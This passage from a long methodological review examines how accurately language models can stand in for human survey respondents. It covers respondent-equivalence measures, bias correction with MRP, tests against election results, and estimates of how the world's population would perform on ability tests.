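Two of the 14 cells covered people aged 10 to 19. NVIDIA's persona set includes only people aged 19 and over, so every simulated member of these cells was 19, compared with 15.5% of the real members. EXAONE's estimates differed from the answers of real 19-year-olds by an average of 7.5 points, and from those of the whole age band by 11.8 points. The survey included only 75 19-year-olds, so these figures are rough.

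Weighting can hide this coverage gap, because an estimate that gives the age band its correct share of the population would still describe nineteen-year-olds. Kim suggests checking the source's age limits, which is free, before choosing the groups.

Without the teenage cells, bias correction with 50 respondents beat ordinary MRP by 2.5 points, which met the registered standard for a real difference, but its advantage over the more detailed MRP was no longer clear.

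Every method that reported its uncertainty understated it. MRP's 95% intervals contained the true figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. When Kim used samples from 2024 to estimate the 2025 figures, interval coverage fell from 69% to 52% as the sample grew. More interviews narrowed the intervals but did not remove the bias from a simplified model or an outdated sample. With Gemini's rates as a fixed prior, coverage for withheld cells was 53% to 56%. Adding simulated rates as a covariate did not correct the understated uncertainty either.

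Part of the shortfall may come from the test itself. Kim fitted MRP to unweighted answers but scored it against weighted ones, and the two sets of cell averages differed by 2 points on average. Coverage was worst for services that almost everyone or almost no one used.

### The value of one model

Kim's exchange rate applies to one survey. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), whose Kim is a different researcher, define a more general one in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*. They give a language model a description of a population and a question, and ask it to estimate the percentage choosing each option. The model's worth is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average:

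r = V / G

G is the model's squared error, summed over the options and averaged over many questions. V is the variance of one person's answer. For a single question, it is the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the options, where θ is the true share of people choosing each one. If the public splits 60 to 40, V is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A model that is typically wrong by 10 points on both options has a G of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so it is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 respondents.

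This unit makes it easy to combine the model with a poll. The researcher counts the model's estimate as r extra respondents:

combined estimate = (n × real share + r × model's share) / (n + r)

The poll's squared error is V / n on average, and the model's is V / r. If the poll is a random sample, its errors have nothing to do with the model's, so the products of the two average out to zero. What remains is

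squared error = (n² × V / n + r² × V / r) / (n + r)² = V / (n + r)

which is the error of a poll with n + r respondents. The same rule gives the 20% weight in Hou and Wang's example of a biased simulation, where the human survey was equivalent to about 100 people and the simulation to about 25.

Pooling accepts some of the model's bias on the question at hand, which rectification would remove, in exchange for a smaller error on average. The value of r has to come from earlier questions with known answers, but a rough value is good enough. Any weight up to 2r is better than ignoring the model, and a weight of 3r increases the squared error by at most 12.5% compared with ignoring it. When Bang and colleagues estimated the weights for a combination of models on six survey programmes and applied them to a seventh, 20 real respondents gave the accuracy of 43, and 100 gave the accuracy of 123.

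The benefit therefore shrinks as the poll gets larger. Adding 23 respondents reduces the typical error by about a third for a 20-person poll, but by only about 1% for a 1,000-person poll.

### What current models are worth, by region

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models, from small open ones to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 961 questions from seven survey programmes. Each model was worth between 6 and 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 the highest at 23 and GPT-6 Astra next at 21. Asking models to answer as sixteen separate personas, instead of stating percentages, did not consistently help.

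For comparison, giving every option an equal share is worth 4 respondents. Using another population's real answer to the same question, such as another country's, is worth 10, more than any of the five open models.

To guard against memorisation, Bang and colleagues also used 250 questions from polls taken in October and early November 2026, after all the models had finished training. On these questions, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents and ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys. The new polls came from nine countries in North America, Western Europe and Australia, where the models do best, so the higher figures do not show that memorisation was unimportant in the older surveys.

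The next table shows how much the worth of the two leading models varied between programmes.

| Survey programme | Where | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | United States | 345 | 56 | 7.3 |
| OpinionQA | United States | 79 | 38 | 3.0 |
| European Social Survey | Europe | 45 | 36 | 7.3 |
| International Social Survey Programme | Several regions | 27 | 25 | 5.1 |
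| Afrobarometer | Africa | 17 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Latinobarómetro | Latin America | 17 | 17 | 5.5 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Worldwide | 13 | 12 | 3.5 |

The figure of 345 comes from only 21 well-known questions, and Bang and colleagues suspect memorisation. Even without that figure, the best model was worth several times as many interviews on American questions as on African or Latin American ones. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, a model worth 79 interviews has a typical error of 5.6 points, and one worth 17 has a typical error of 12.1 points.

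Part of this gap arises because some surveys have answers closer to an even split, which makes them easier to guess, rather than because the model knows less about particular regions. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth about six times as much as assuming equal shares on the European survey and five times as much on Afrobarometer, so those two results are closer than they first appear. On OpinionQA it was worth 26 times as much. A shortage of web text from Africa and Latin America would produce this pattern, but the study did not examine training data.

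The model's worth in interviews also varies widely between questions. On about three-quarters of the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 did better than 23 random people would. But the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its total squared error, and a researcher with one important question cannot know beforehand whether it belongs to that tenth.

### Why more models add so little

If the sixteen models had made unrelated errors, together they would have been worth 207 respondents. They were worth 25, compared with 23 for the best model alone, even though Bang and colleagues chose the weights already knowing the answers.

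The reason is error correlation, which is close to 1 when two models tend to be wrong in the same direction by similar amounts and 0 when their errors are unrelated. Averaging two equally good models multiplies the worth of one by

2 / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. At 0 the worth doubles. At 0.8 it rises by only 11%. For GPT and Claude models of similar strength, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.81. Most pairs are also unequal, and the weaker model tends to make the stronger one's errors along with some of its own. Across all 120 pairs, the median gain over the stronger model was 2.7%. Running the same model twice and averaging the results gained 1% to 3%.

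Bang and colleagues also calculate from the overlap that, on the older surveys, no weighted average of these models could be worth more than about 31 respondents. Adding new models with similar overlap would not raise this limit. They suggest that all the models draw on much the same public record and lack the same information. A model with web search, or one trained on surveys, might exceed the limit, but they did not test either.

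Agreement between models is poor evidence that their estimates are right. The two strongest models' estimates were almost three times closer to each other, in squared distance, than to the real results. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best model missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

Disagreement between models is more informative, especially about differences between groups. Zerhoudi tested whether it could identify bad estimates, meaning those wrong by more than 10 points. When a bad estimate was paired at random with a good one, the models disagreed more about the bad one 71% of the time for a single country's opinion, and 87% of the time for the difference between two countries. An error that all the models make equally for both countries cancels out when one country's estimate is subtracted from the other's. The errors that remain are more likely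 to make the models disagree.

This is still only a way to decide what to check first. Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement. Of the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 55% were wrong by more than 10 points, down from 64% before the exclusion.

### Why real answers add so much

Correlated errors become an advantage when one of the true answers is known. Suppose a model estimates that 50% of all adults and 62% of young adults support a policy, and a poll finds 44% support among all adults. If the model is too high by the same amount for both, its 12-point difference is right, and the estimate for young adults should be 44 + 12 = 56%. Bang and colleagues call this an anchor. When the two errors are equal in size, it multiplies the model's worth by

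1 / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is now the correlation between one model's errors on two related quantities. At 0.8, the worth becomes 2.5 times as large. Below 0.5 the anchor makes the estimate worse, because subtracting two weakly related errors leaves more error than there was at the start. Borrowed corrections between countries use the same subtraction, and so does Kim's covariate in a looser form.

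Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from five weekly polls that YouGov ran for *The Economist*, estimating answers for twenty groups defined by demographics and politics. The model's worth is measured here in respondents from the group being estimated.

| Source of the group estimate | Worth |
|---|---|
| The poll's overall result, used for every group | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 alone | 27 |
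| Overall result plus the model's predicted difference | 116 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with the overall result in its prompt | 163 |

Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction, and the model uses the overall result somewhat better when it appears in the prompt. Weaker models also gained. GPT-6-luna, the least accurate of the GPT and Claude models, went from 6 to 36. But the three smallest open models did not benefit in a separate test on party groups, where they remained less accurate than the overall result alone.

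The method worked less well for some minorities. Given the poll's overall result, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as those from samples of 103 Black and 118 Hispanic respondents. The poll included about 170 Black and 200 Hispanic respondents, so its own samples were still the better source for these groups.

Including real answers to other survey questions in the prompt can also help. On the same polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents for the whole population without any real answers. Adding the other twelve models tested raised this to 33. Including real results from three other questions raised it to 39, and including results from half of the survey raised it to 51. The gain was largest, more than fivefold for the strongest models, when the prompt included a question from the same set, such as the popularity of another politician.

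These results helped much only when they came from the same survey. In a control experiment on four of the weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents on its own, 31 with results from other pollsters that week, 33 with the same pollster's results from the week before, and 54 with other results from the same survey. Because the questions in one survey share respondents, part of this gain may come from predicting a sample's chance lean towards one party rather than public opinion. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions share such effects.

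Asking people every question is a better use of a budget than having a model predict some of their answers. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking every question and pooling the results with Claude Fable 5.2's estimates is as accurate as surveying 81 respondents. Asking twice as many people half of the questions, and letting the model predict the rest from their answers, is equivalent to surveying 72. A recent poll with the same question is better than either. For 44 repeated questions, the previous result, typically 12 days old, was by itself as accurate as a survey of 286 respondents.

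Bang and colleagues developed these tests on polls up to 6 November, then froze the procedure and ran it once on two later polls. The best single model was equivalent to 33 respondents, and eleven models combined were equivalent to 34. Supplying the overall result made group estimates equivalent to between 3.7 and 9.8 times as many respondents as before.

### How many simulated answers to trust

Knowing how many human respondents a model is worth on average does not give the researcher a reliable uncertainty range for a new question. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) starts from this problem. In one illustration, 40% of people would say yes, but the model answers yes 60% of the time. An interval based on six or fewer simulated answers is too wide to be useful, and by about 18 answers it no longer includes 40%.

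The method uses similar questions that people have already answered to choose k, the number of simulated answers to use. The researcher builds an interval from the first simulated answer to each question, then from the first two, the first three and so on, and counts at each step how many intervals miss the human average. k is the largest number reached before the share of misses exceeds half the allowed rate. For a 95% interval, that limit is 2.5%.

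The limit is half the allowed rate because the human average is only an estimate of the true value. When an interval lies entirely above the true value, the human average falls below the true value about half the time, and the check then always records a miss. The rest of the time, the human average may fall inside the interval, so the check could detect as few as half of the real misses.

With m earlier questions and an allowed miss rate of α, the interval contains the truth with a probability of at least about

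1 − α − √(2 / m)

The guarantee holds for any language model, because a poor one produces a small k and a wide interval. It applies on average over questions of the same kind, not to each question, and it is strict only with many earlier questions. With 231 earlier questions and a 5% allowed miss rate, the guaranteed coverage is only about 86%. In experiments, the miss rates on new questions were close to or below the target.

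Huang and colleagues also interpret k as a number of people. They imagine the model as a call centre with a fixed staff of real people, one of whom answers each time the researcher calls. After enough calls, the researcher knows what the staff think, and further calls add nothing about the public. Huang and colleagues estimate the number of staff by dividing k by the factor they used to widen the intervals.

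On 385 Pew questions from OpinionQA, GPT-4o could stand in for an estimated 58 human respondents, the most of eight models. On 412 maths questions for pupils aged 11 to 14, no model could stand in for more than about 20. Part of the difference may come from the personas, which had twelve traits, including party and ideology, for the Pew questions, but only sex, age and eligibility for free school meals for the maths questions.

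The count depends on the definition as well as the model. When Bang and colleagues applied a formula from Huang and colleagues' theory to their own data, it gave about half as many respondents as r. A slightly less strict version of the formula gave almost the same number as r. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so these measures are better for comparing models than for deciding exactly how many interviews to cancel.

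Two other approaches answer related questions. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) estimates how many simulated answers can be added to a survey of real people, at each weight a researcher might give them, before the intervals stop being reliable. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) ask how much data a conventional machine-learning model needs to match a language model's predictions. In a long-running American survey of household finances, the conventional model needed considerable data for some economic variables and much less for others.

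### Where the comparisons differ

| | Kim | Bang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8 on digital services | 961 from older surveys, 452 from new polls | 385 on opinions, 412 in maths |
| People | South Koreans | Many countries in the older surveys, nine rich ones in the new polls | American adults, pupils on one learning platform |
| Models | 2 | 16 | 8, mostly from 2024 or earlier |
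| Estimate | Use of each service in 14 cells | Share choosing each option, for everyone and for groups | Average answer, or share answering correctly |
| Baselines | MRP, raking, direct estimation, last year's survey | Random respondents, other populations' answers, earlier polls | An equivalent number of real respondents |
| Left untested | Opinions, other countries, several missing groups at once | MRP with individual records, links between answers | Estimates for groups, comparison with MRP |

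The choice of baseline explains much of the apparent conflict over small groups. In Kim's comparison, MRP usually beat the simulated panel. Bang and colleagues found that a language model given the overall result was worth 163 respondents from the group, while a statistical model without simulation was worth only 16. Kim's MRP used individual people's answers to the question, whereas Bang and colleagues worked only from published totals.

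The overall result behind the figure of 163 came from polls of 1,381 to 3,166 registered voters. A pollster who had paid for those interviews could run MRP on the individual records. In Kim's survey, MRP with 800 respondents was off by an average of 3 points per cell, while 163 interviews would give a typical error of about 4 points on an evenly divided question. The two studies measured error differently and asked about different things, so this comparison does not show which method is better, but it suggests that the model's advantage could shrink or disappear once MRP has the same interviews. The model is more clearly useful to someone who has only the published total.

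Neither study had answers from people the surveys could not reach. Kim withheld groups that the Korean survey had interviewed, and Bang and colleagues scored the models against published polls. If a poll and a model miss the same people, the scores could therefore overstate the model's value.

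## Tests against election results

Election results include the votes of people who never answer surveys. If a poll and a language model overlook the same people, comparing both with the result exposes their errors.

Researchers have tested two designs against election results. In the first, the model receives personas and predicts how each would vote. In the second, the model reads real people's social media posts and records who they seem to be and whom they seem to support. *AI polls are fake polls*, published in election forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin, objects that a poll gathers new data, while simulating respondents "produces no new data". This objection applies only to the first design.

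Both designs also have to deal with turnout. The target population is the people who will vote, and no census lists them beforehand. A sample with the right mix of adults can therefore still have the wrong mix of voters.

### Simulated voters in the 2026 midterms

In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight's researchers forecast 14 competitive US Senate races. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote, so the model cannot have had access to the results. They drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million population cells, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

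The table compares the forecasts with the same day's polling averages. The typical error is the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). The last row can be calculated from the two rows above it, because the squared typical error equals the squared average lean plus the variance of the remaining error.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |
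| Typical error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without the lean | about 6.0 points | about 5.1 points |

The simulation did worse on every measure, and its larger lean accounted for about two thirds of its extra squared error. The personas matched the 2024 result, so the lean probably came from how the model predicted these people would vote in 2026, or from who turned out.

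Verasight sells human surveys, so it had an interest in this outcome, but freezing the forecasts left it little room to influence the comparison. The evidence is also limited, because 14 races in one election tend to share the same national swing and so provide much less information than 14 separate elections would. The researchers scored both methods on the preliminary returns of 5 November, and later counts may change the figures slightly.

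Election returns do not show how each demographic group voted, so the researchers checked the group results against another survey, the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated voters usually matched the direction of group differences (correlation 0.79) but understated their size. In Pew's test, simulated respondents exaggerated such differences, so this distortion also varies between setups. The errors were largest for young voters, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. Party and past vote are least informative about these people, and matching the table to the 2024 result does not help predict their choices.

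The polls' own lean toward Republicans may arise partly because some people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 no longer say so. A pollster who weights those who still say so up to Trump's true share of the vote gives them too much influence. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, estimated before the election that this made a typical national poll one or two points too favourable to Republicans. A model that learned Trump voters' opinions from such polls could overestimate their loyalty in the same way.

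An academic forecast of the House elections made the opposite error. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. The model then answered questions about turnout and candidate choice in stages based on research into how people answer surveys. The researchers used MRP to turn one week of answers into national and district estimates.

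Jonaitis and colleagues estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 percentage points, ten points above the polling average of 8.7. Giving the personas biographies, memories and news had moved the estimate toward Democrats compared with using demographic traits alone. They list leftward bias among the method's remaining problems.

Measured against the election result, that apparent error was half as large. Montanaro and Conley (2026), in *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*, report that Democrats won the House vote by 56% to 42%. The simulated lead was about five points too large, and the polls' lead was about five points too small. Averaging the two would have given 13.7 points, almost exactly right, but nobody could have known beforehand that the errors would cancel. One national figure from one week is not enough to rank the methods.

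### The 2024 European Parliament elections

An election held in several countries can show whether accuracy depends on the country. *United in Diversity?* (Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2024) predicted the June 2024 European Parliament elections in all 27 member states. Its personas were based on 26,047 eligible voters who had taken part in Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, a year earlier. Each persona included age, gender, education, occupation, class and type of area, along with four attitudes: interest in politics, left-right position, views on European integration and trust in the EU. The prompt also listed the parties competing in that person's country.

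The researchers collected the predictions before the vote and applied the survey's weights to them. With English prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, while the actual average was 49%. It named the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries. Its estimates of the parties' vote shares were off by an average of 7 to 15 points, depending on the country.

Overestimating turnout can also distort the vote shares, because people who stay at home may prefer different parties. Suppose that 49 of 100 adults vote and 55% of them choose one party. If the model wrongly predicts that another 34 will vote, and 35% of those choose that party, its predicted share falls to 47%. The weights cannot prevent this, because the sample already matches the adult population and the error comes from predicting who will vote.

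The predictions were more accurate for Western countries with widely used languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. A shortage of training text could explain this. For turnout, a simpler explanation is that the predictions varied less between countries than real turnout did, so the model did best where many people voted. Predicted vote shares were less accurate for parties other than greens and the left. The model underestimated support for the far right in Germany, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-based predictions for the European elections differ greatly from conventional polls* (2024).

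Von der Heyde and colleagues also tested prompts in German, French, Polish, Swedish and Slovak. Prompting in the local language generally made the turnout predictions worse, though it made no difference in Poland. For vote shares, English worked better in Germany and Sweden and slightly worse in France and Poland.

Without the four attitudes, the predictions were even worse in every language. This dependence limits the method's usefulness, because the attitudes came from a large human survey that was already a year old. Changing the model did not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 overestimated turnout even more, and the small Mistral 7B often produced "difficult to say with certainty" instead of a usable prediction.

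### Reading what real people wrote

In the second design, the model replaces the interviewer instead of the respondent. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2026) applied this design to the 2020 US presidential election in five steps.

They first collected posts on Twitter, now called X, that mentioned Trump or Biden in the weeks before the vote. Their main sample had 4,459 accounts with at least ten posts each, and a larger sample had 30,154 accounts with at least five.

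OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then assigned each user an age group, sex, ethnicity, income, education, 2016 vote and 2020 vote based on their profile and posts. The 2020 options included not voting. The model inferred each user's state in a separate step. For comparison, 2,492 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, also labelled the main sample.

The labels placed each account in one of 117,844 cells, such as black men aged 55 to 64 in Alabama with no degree, a household income of $50,000 to $75,000 and a Republican vote in 2016. Cerina and Duch took most of the population counts from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and estimated how many people in each cell had voted for each party in 2016.

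The fourth step was MRP with an added correction. Ordinary MRP assumes that, within a cell, users who post about the candidates vote like everyone else. But a site may attract one party's supporters within every cell. The correction compares how thoroughly the sample covers a party's supporters with how thoroughly it covers everyone else:

corrected log-odds = log-odds among the sampled accounts − log[(n₁ / N₁) / (n₀ / N₀)]

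Here n₁ is the number of sampled accounts that support the party, and N₁ is the number of its supporters in the population. The same counts for everyone else are n₀ and N₀. Suppose a party has the support of 45% of the population but only 30% of the accounts. The ratio in the square brackets is (0.30 / 0.45) / (0.70 / 0.55), or 0.52. In a cell where half the accounts support the party, the uncorrected odds are 1 and the corrected odds are 1 / 0.52, or 1.91, so the estimate rises from 50% to 66%.

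In simulations with invented populations, this kind of selection raised the typical error of ordinary MRP by 8.4 points compared with random sampling. The correction reduced that increase to 2.8 points. The formula requires the party's true national support, which nobody knows before the election, so Cerina and Duch used national figures from the polling aggregator FiveThirtyEight. Human polls therefore still supplied the national level, and the social media data mainly helped estimate how support varied between states.

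The last step was to compare the state estimates with the election results. All but the last two rows of this table use the corrected MRP. The Republican-Democratic margin is the difference between the two parties' shares.

| Source of the state estimates | Average lean on the margin | Typical error | Results inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with ten posts, GPT-3.5's labels | 5 points toward Democrats | 6 points | 65% |
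| Accounts with five posts, GPT-3.5's labels | 9 toward Democrats | 10 | 14% |
| Accounts with ten posts, crowd workers' labels | 9 toward Democrats | 11 | 47% |
| Crowd workers' own voting intentions | none | 9 | 84% |
| American National Election Studies | none | 3 | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight | 4 toward Democrats | 5 | 88% |
| 2016 results plus the true national swing | 1 toward Republicans | 3 | not applicable |

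The best social media estimates were almost as accurate as FiveThirtyEight's, and labelling cost about one cent per account, but the estimates' intervals were much too narrow. Some of their lean toward Democrats probably came from the polls that supplied the national figures. Cerina and Duch also found that the correction did not fully make up for the shortage of Republicans.

The sample of 30,154 accounts did worse than a sample a seventh its size. Cerina and Duch attribute this mainly to poorer labels, which were based on five posts per person instead of ten and so had less information to draw on. The larger sample also narrowed the intervals, which helps explain why so many results fell outside them.

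For comparison, the last row shows that adding the same national change to every state's 2016 result gave a typical error of only 3 points. This isn't a usable forecast because it requires knowing the true national change, but most of what remains to be predicted is how states depart from that change. GPT-3.5's best labels explained 22% of these departures for the Democratic vote and a little over 40% for the Republican vote, while FiveThirtyEight explained about 60% for both.

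### Why poststratification works better on real accounts

Giving an account extra weight increases the influence of something a person wrote, whereas giving a persona extra weight increases the influence of a model's guess. Each record in the second design belongs to one person, so the main question is again who is missing and whether they resemble the others in their cell. MRP and the correction for party support both address this question.

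Estimates from multilevel regression and poststratification still depend on accurate labels. If the language model labels a middle-income Democrat as rich, the multilevel model treats that person's vote as evidence about rich people, and poststratification then applies it to the wrong cells. GPT-3.5 had a strong tendency to mislabel users in this way. Compared with the labels two closely agreeing humans would produce, its labels would move a net 590 out of every 1,000 users into the top income group and count 183 people without a degree as graduates. Nobody knew the users' real traits, so some of the difference may reflect the crowd workers' mistakes.

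GPT-3.5 and the crowd workers agreed more often on party than on turnout. When both assigned a user to one of the two main parties, they chose the same party 97% of the time. But of the 649 users whom at least one of them labeled as unlikely to vote, both gave that label to only 71. Posts about a candidate often reveal a preference, but they are a much weaker guide to whether someone will vote.

The difference between the designs also shrinks when users write little about politics. If a real user posts only about basketball, the model has to infer that person's vote from apparent age, race or region, much as it would for a persona, so the recorded vote is largely a guess.

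### A live test in 2024

GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so it could have included how each state voted in 2020. Cerina and Duch acknowledge that this could explain their results but think it unlikely, because the model labelled one user at a time and would have had to adjust each label to fit a total it was never asked to produce. Their stronger answer is a live version of the method, which Cerina ran for *PoSSUM* (2025) during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a version of GPT-4o whose training had ended in October 2023.

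Searching only for political posts would have found people with an unusual interest in politics, so Cerina gave equal weight to searches for topics trending that day. The model removed organisations, bots and people outside the United States. It then filled quotas for sex, age, income, race and 2020 vote, reading more posts from users found through the trending topics. MRP produced the state estimates.

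The final poll, with 1,054 users, predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Repeating the 2020 map would have been right in 45, which makes this result less impressive. But the poll correctly predicted five of the six states that changed sides, missing only Nevada, and the model could not have seen the results.

The margins were less accurate. The typical error was 7.3 points across all contests, largely because the MRP model pulled strongly partisan states toward the average. In the seven swing states it was about 3 points, though Cerina did not rank those states correctly. Only 61% of the results fell inside the 90% intervals. The poll also missed the shift of Hispanic voters toward Republicans, which probably explains its errors in Nevada and Arizona.

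### What elections cannot show

Researchers use election results to check estimated totals for places, so errors that cancel out between groups can go unnoticed. Elections are also rare, so researchers have few chances to test whether a correction that worked once will work again.

Vote choice is unusually easy to predict. Party predicts it well, the previous result provides a good starting point for every state, and pollsters publish new figures almost daily during a campaign. According to Verasight, the votes GPT-3 gave Argyle and colleagues' personas, which included party and ideology, matched the real participants' votes about 90% of the time. A question about pension rules or water charges may have no past result, no current polls and only a weak connection to party. Simulated respondents have made much larger errors on unfamiliar opinion questions than on presidential approval.

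Cerina and Duch expect the second design to work beyond politics only where many users express clear views on the subject and their profiles show the traits that affect who uses the site. Millions of people post about presidential candidates, but few post about water charges, and those few probably care about the issue far more than most people do.

Verasight has also had its simulated respondents answer several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before it was published. This will allow a test against answers the model cannot have read, although the comparison will be with survey responses instead of vote counts.

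## Estimating the abilities of the world's population from narrow samples

Election results include the votes of people who never answer surveys, but there is no similar record of people's abilities. When an AI developer announces that a model has reached "human level" on a test, it is comparing the model with the people who took the test, who are rarely typical of humanity.

Whether a model scores above or below human level can depend on which people it is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, experts in the relevant field get about 70% of the questions right. Each question has four options, so people who guessed every time would get about 25%. A model that scores 50% is well below the experts but well above members of the public who can only guess.

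Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the world's population as the reference group for every test. They cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that AI researchers often use small or convenient human samples, give people and models different questions, and report no uncertainty. Because nobody has tested the world's population, Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate how it would do.

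### The people behind the test results

The method starts from questions that people have already answered. Romero and colleagues took these questions from five sources and left out any that required a picture.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds enrolled in grade 7 or above, in 57 countries | 64 on mathematics, reading and science |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 in dozens of countries | 300 on mathematics and science |
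| ICAR | In the original sample, about 97,000 people from 199 countries, mostly students, about 75% of them in the United States | 25 on reasoning |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 people in the United Kingdom, from a study that recruited at ages 40 to 69 | 13 on reasoning, with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and United Kingdom, aged 19 to 78 | 401 on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and handling information |

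PISA and TIMSS are international school assessments, ICAR is a free set of cognitive tests, and ReliabilityBench is a set of questions for checking language models. PISA has the most careful sampling of the five sources. Its 400,000 to 450,000 pupils represent about 20 million 15-year-olds, only about one in 400 of the world's people. None of the five has a representative sample of adults in poorer countries.

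### From a success rate to a difficulty level

For each question, the language model receives a description of the people tested, the question and the percentage who answered correctly. It then estimates the percentage of the world's population that would answer correctly under similar exam conditions.

One PISA question gives the formula n/P = 140 for men's walking, where n is steps per minute and P is step length in metres. Pupils have to work out the speed of Bernard, whose steps are 0.80 metres long, in metres per minute and kilometres per hour. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the pupils succeeded. The prompt includes this figure and an instruction to consider age, health, access to education, forgetting, cognitive decline and other factors.

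Romero and colleagues convert the model's answer into a level on a logarithmic scale:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the estimated share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the base of the scale, initially 10. If the model answers 8%, the level is −log₁₀(0.08), or about 1.10. The pupils' rate of 19% would have given 0.72. Questions that 10% to 100% of people can answer fall between levels 0 and 1, those that 1% to 10% can answer fall between 1 and 2, and so on. Another version of the formula in the same paper adds half a level to every question, so that whole numbers fall in the middle of these bands instead of at their edges.

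A logarithmic scale makes some errors look small. If the true figure were 4% instead of 8%, the level would rise by only 0.3, to 1.40. The top of the scale is harder to defend. Level 5 means that one person in 100,000 would succeed, or about one of the 97,000 people in the original ICAR sample. School tests contain few questions that hard, because such questions reveal almost nothing about ordinary pupils.

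### Recalibrating the scales

Each question also has a level for each of 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural science. These levels come from ADeLe, an earlier framework in which a language model rates the question using written rubrics, so they don't depend on anyone's answers. ADeLe assumed that each additional level would make success about ten times rarer, whatever the kind of demand.

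Romero and colleagues tested this assumption against the estimates for the world's population. For volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need for the task, they took the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each rubric level and fitted a straight line. The slope was 1.50, so each level of volume raised the difficulty by 1.5 levels on the base-10 scale. This divides the success rate by 10^1.5, or about 32, which becomes the new base for volume.

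The last column below shows how rare success at rubric level 3 would be compared with level 1, according to the new bases. With a base of 10, every value in that column would be 1/100.

| Demand | Slope | New base | Success at level 3, relative to level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1.50 | 32.0 | about 1/1,000 |
| Attention | 1.24 | 17.2 | about 1/300 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 0.83 | 6.7 | about 1/45 |
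| Knowledge | 0.71 | 5.1 | about 1/26 |
| Comprehension | 0.20 | 1.6 | about 1/2.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.10 | 1.3 | about 1/1.6 |

A base near 1 means that questions with higher ratings are barely harder for people. So a model that rises from level 1 to level 3 in comprehension overtakes far fewer people than one that makes the same rise in volume. After recalibration, Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI systems compare better with people on knowledge than on other abilities.

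They take the low base for comprehension as a sign that its upper levels need harder questions. Guessing may also lower the base, because people who know nothing answer a four-option question correctly about 25% of the time, so its difficulty can't rise much above level 0.6. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple choice.

The new bases are rough. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for atypicality, or how unusual a task is, explains only 12% of the variation between them. The slope for social understanding was negative, probably because there were too few questions at the higher levels. A negative slope would mean that questions get easier as they demand more social understanding. The estimated difficulties also come from language models, so the bases can't be more accurate than those estimates.

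### Why this is not poststratification

Romero and colleagues call the adjustment "LLM-assisted post-stratification", but poststratification needs an average and a population share for every cell, and their prompt contains neither. Giving the model a list of factors that should matter and having it account for all of them in a single number is closer to asking a well-read teacher for an estimate.

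A researcher can check the parts of a poststratified estimate for errors, such as an outdated census share or a cell average based on too few people. When a model answers 8%, the researcher can't tell whether it underestimated how many adults finished secondary school and overestimated how much those adults remember, with the two errors cancelling out. The model also writes a short rationale, which Romero and colleagues keep for auditing, but a plausible rationale does not establish how the model arrived at its number.

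PISA alone couldn't provide the necessary cell averages. Everyone in its sample is about 15 and in school, so the data cannot show how success changes with age or with leaving school early. Even a multilevel model can't estimate the effect of age without data from people of different ages.

### Checking the estimates against a simple baseline

Romero and colleagues checked the method on groups whose results they already knew. They gave the models one group's success rate on a question, such as the rate for women or for pupils in one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. The obvious baseline is to use the group's rate as the estimate for everyone.

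How hard this baseline is to beat depends on the size of the group, because the group is part of the whole:

overall rate − group's rate = (1 − w) × (rate for everyone else − group's rate)

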